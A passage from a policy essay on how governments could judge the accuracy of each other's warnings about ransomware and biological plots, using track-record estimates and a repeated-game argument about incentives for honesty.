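The estimate leaves out unanswered notices and adds one imaginary confirmed notice and one imaginary refuted one. For ransomware, this gives 28 out of 32, or 88%. The added notices give a sender with no record an estimate of 50% and prevent a single confirmed notice from producing an estimate of 100%.

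The ten unsettled ransomware notices could lower the estimate to 67% if all were false, or raise it to 90% if all were true. A sender could also improve its score by reporting well-known malware, so a notice should count only if it contained something new to the recipient. Because a recipient could wrongly mark an embarrassing notice as refuted, the two sides should list their disagreements rather than average them.

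### Why accuracy pays in frequent exchanges

Qi Haotian, also replying to Chan, recommends repeated interactions to build trust. Repetition can also give each government a reason to be honest. Suppose that each accurate notice earns its sender one unit of future help. A false notice would earn five units once, but the other side would discover the lie and stop cooperating. If the governments exchange notices monthly and the channel has a 95% chance of surviving each month, the expected future help is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 19 units. A government that lied would therefore give up 19 units to gain five.

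If the channel had only an 80% chance of surviving each month, future help would be worth 4 units, and a government would gain more by lying. A government that expects a dispute over Taiwan to close the channel soon therefore has less reason to be honest. The calculation also assumes that the other side discovers the lie. Repeated exchanges do much less to discourage omissions, because the other side may never notice them.

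Serious biological plots are probably too rare for this incentive to work. If one occurred every ten years, a channel with a 95% chance of surviving each month would have about a 0.2% chance of lasting until the next. A government could also be far more tempted to lie about a biological attack than about ransomware. If its own laboratory had caused an outbreak, it might want to blame a terrorist, even if that damaged its reputation for sending accurate notices about malware.

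A good record on ransomware would show that the other side's staff check their facts and answer promptly, but not that its leaders would tell the truth about a pandemic. In a biological emergency, the country that receives a warning should therefore consider how much it would lose by acting on a false one. China could hold a parcel of DNA in Shanghai for a day while someone checks the customer's employer, even if it thought the American warning was probably wrong, because the delay would do little harm. Arresting the customer or accusing a government would require much stronger evidence.
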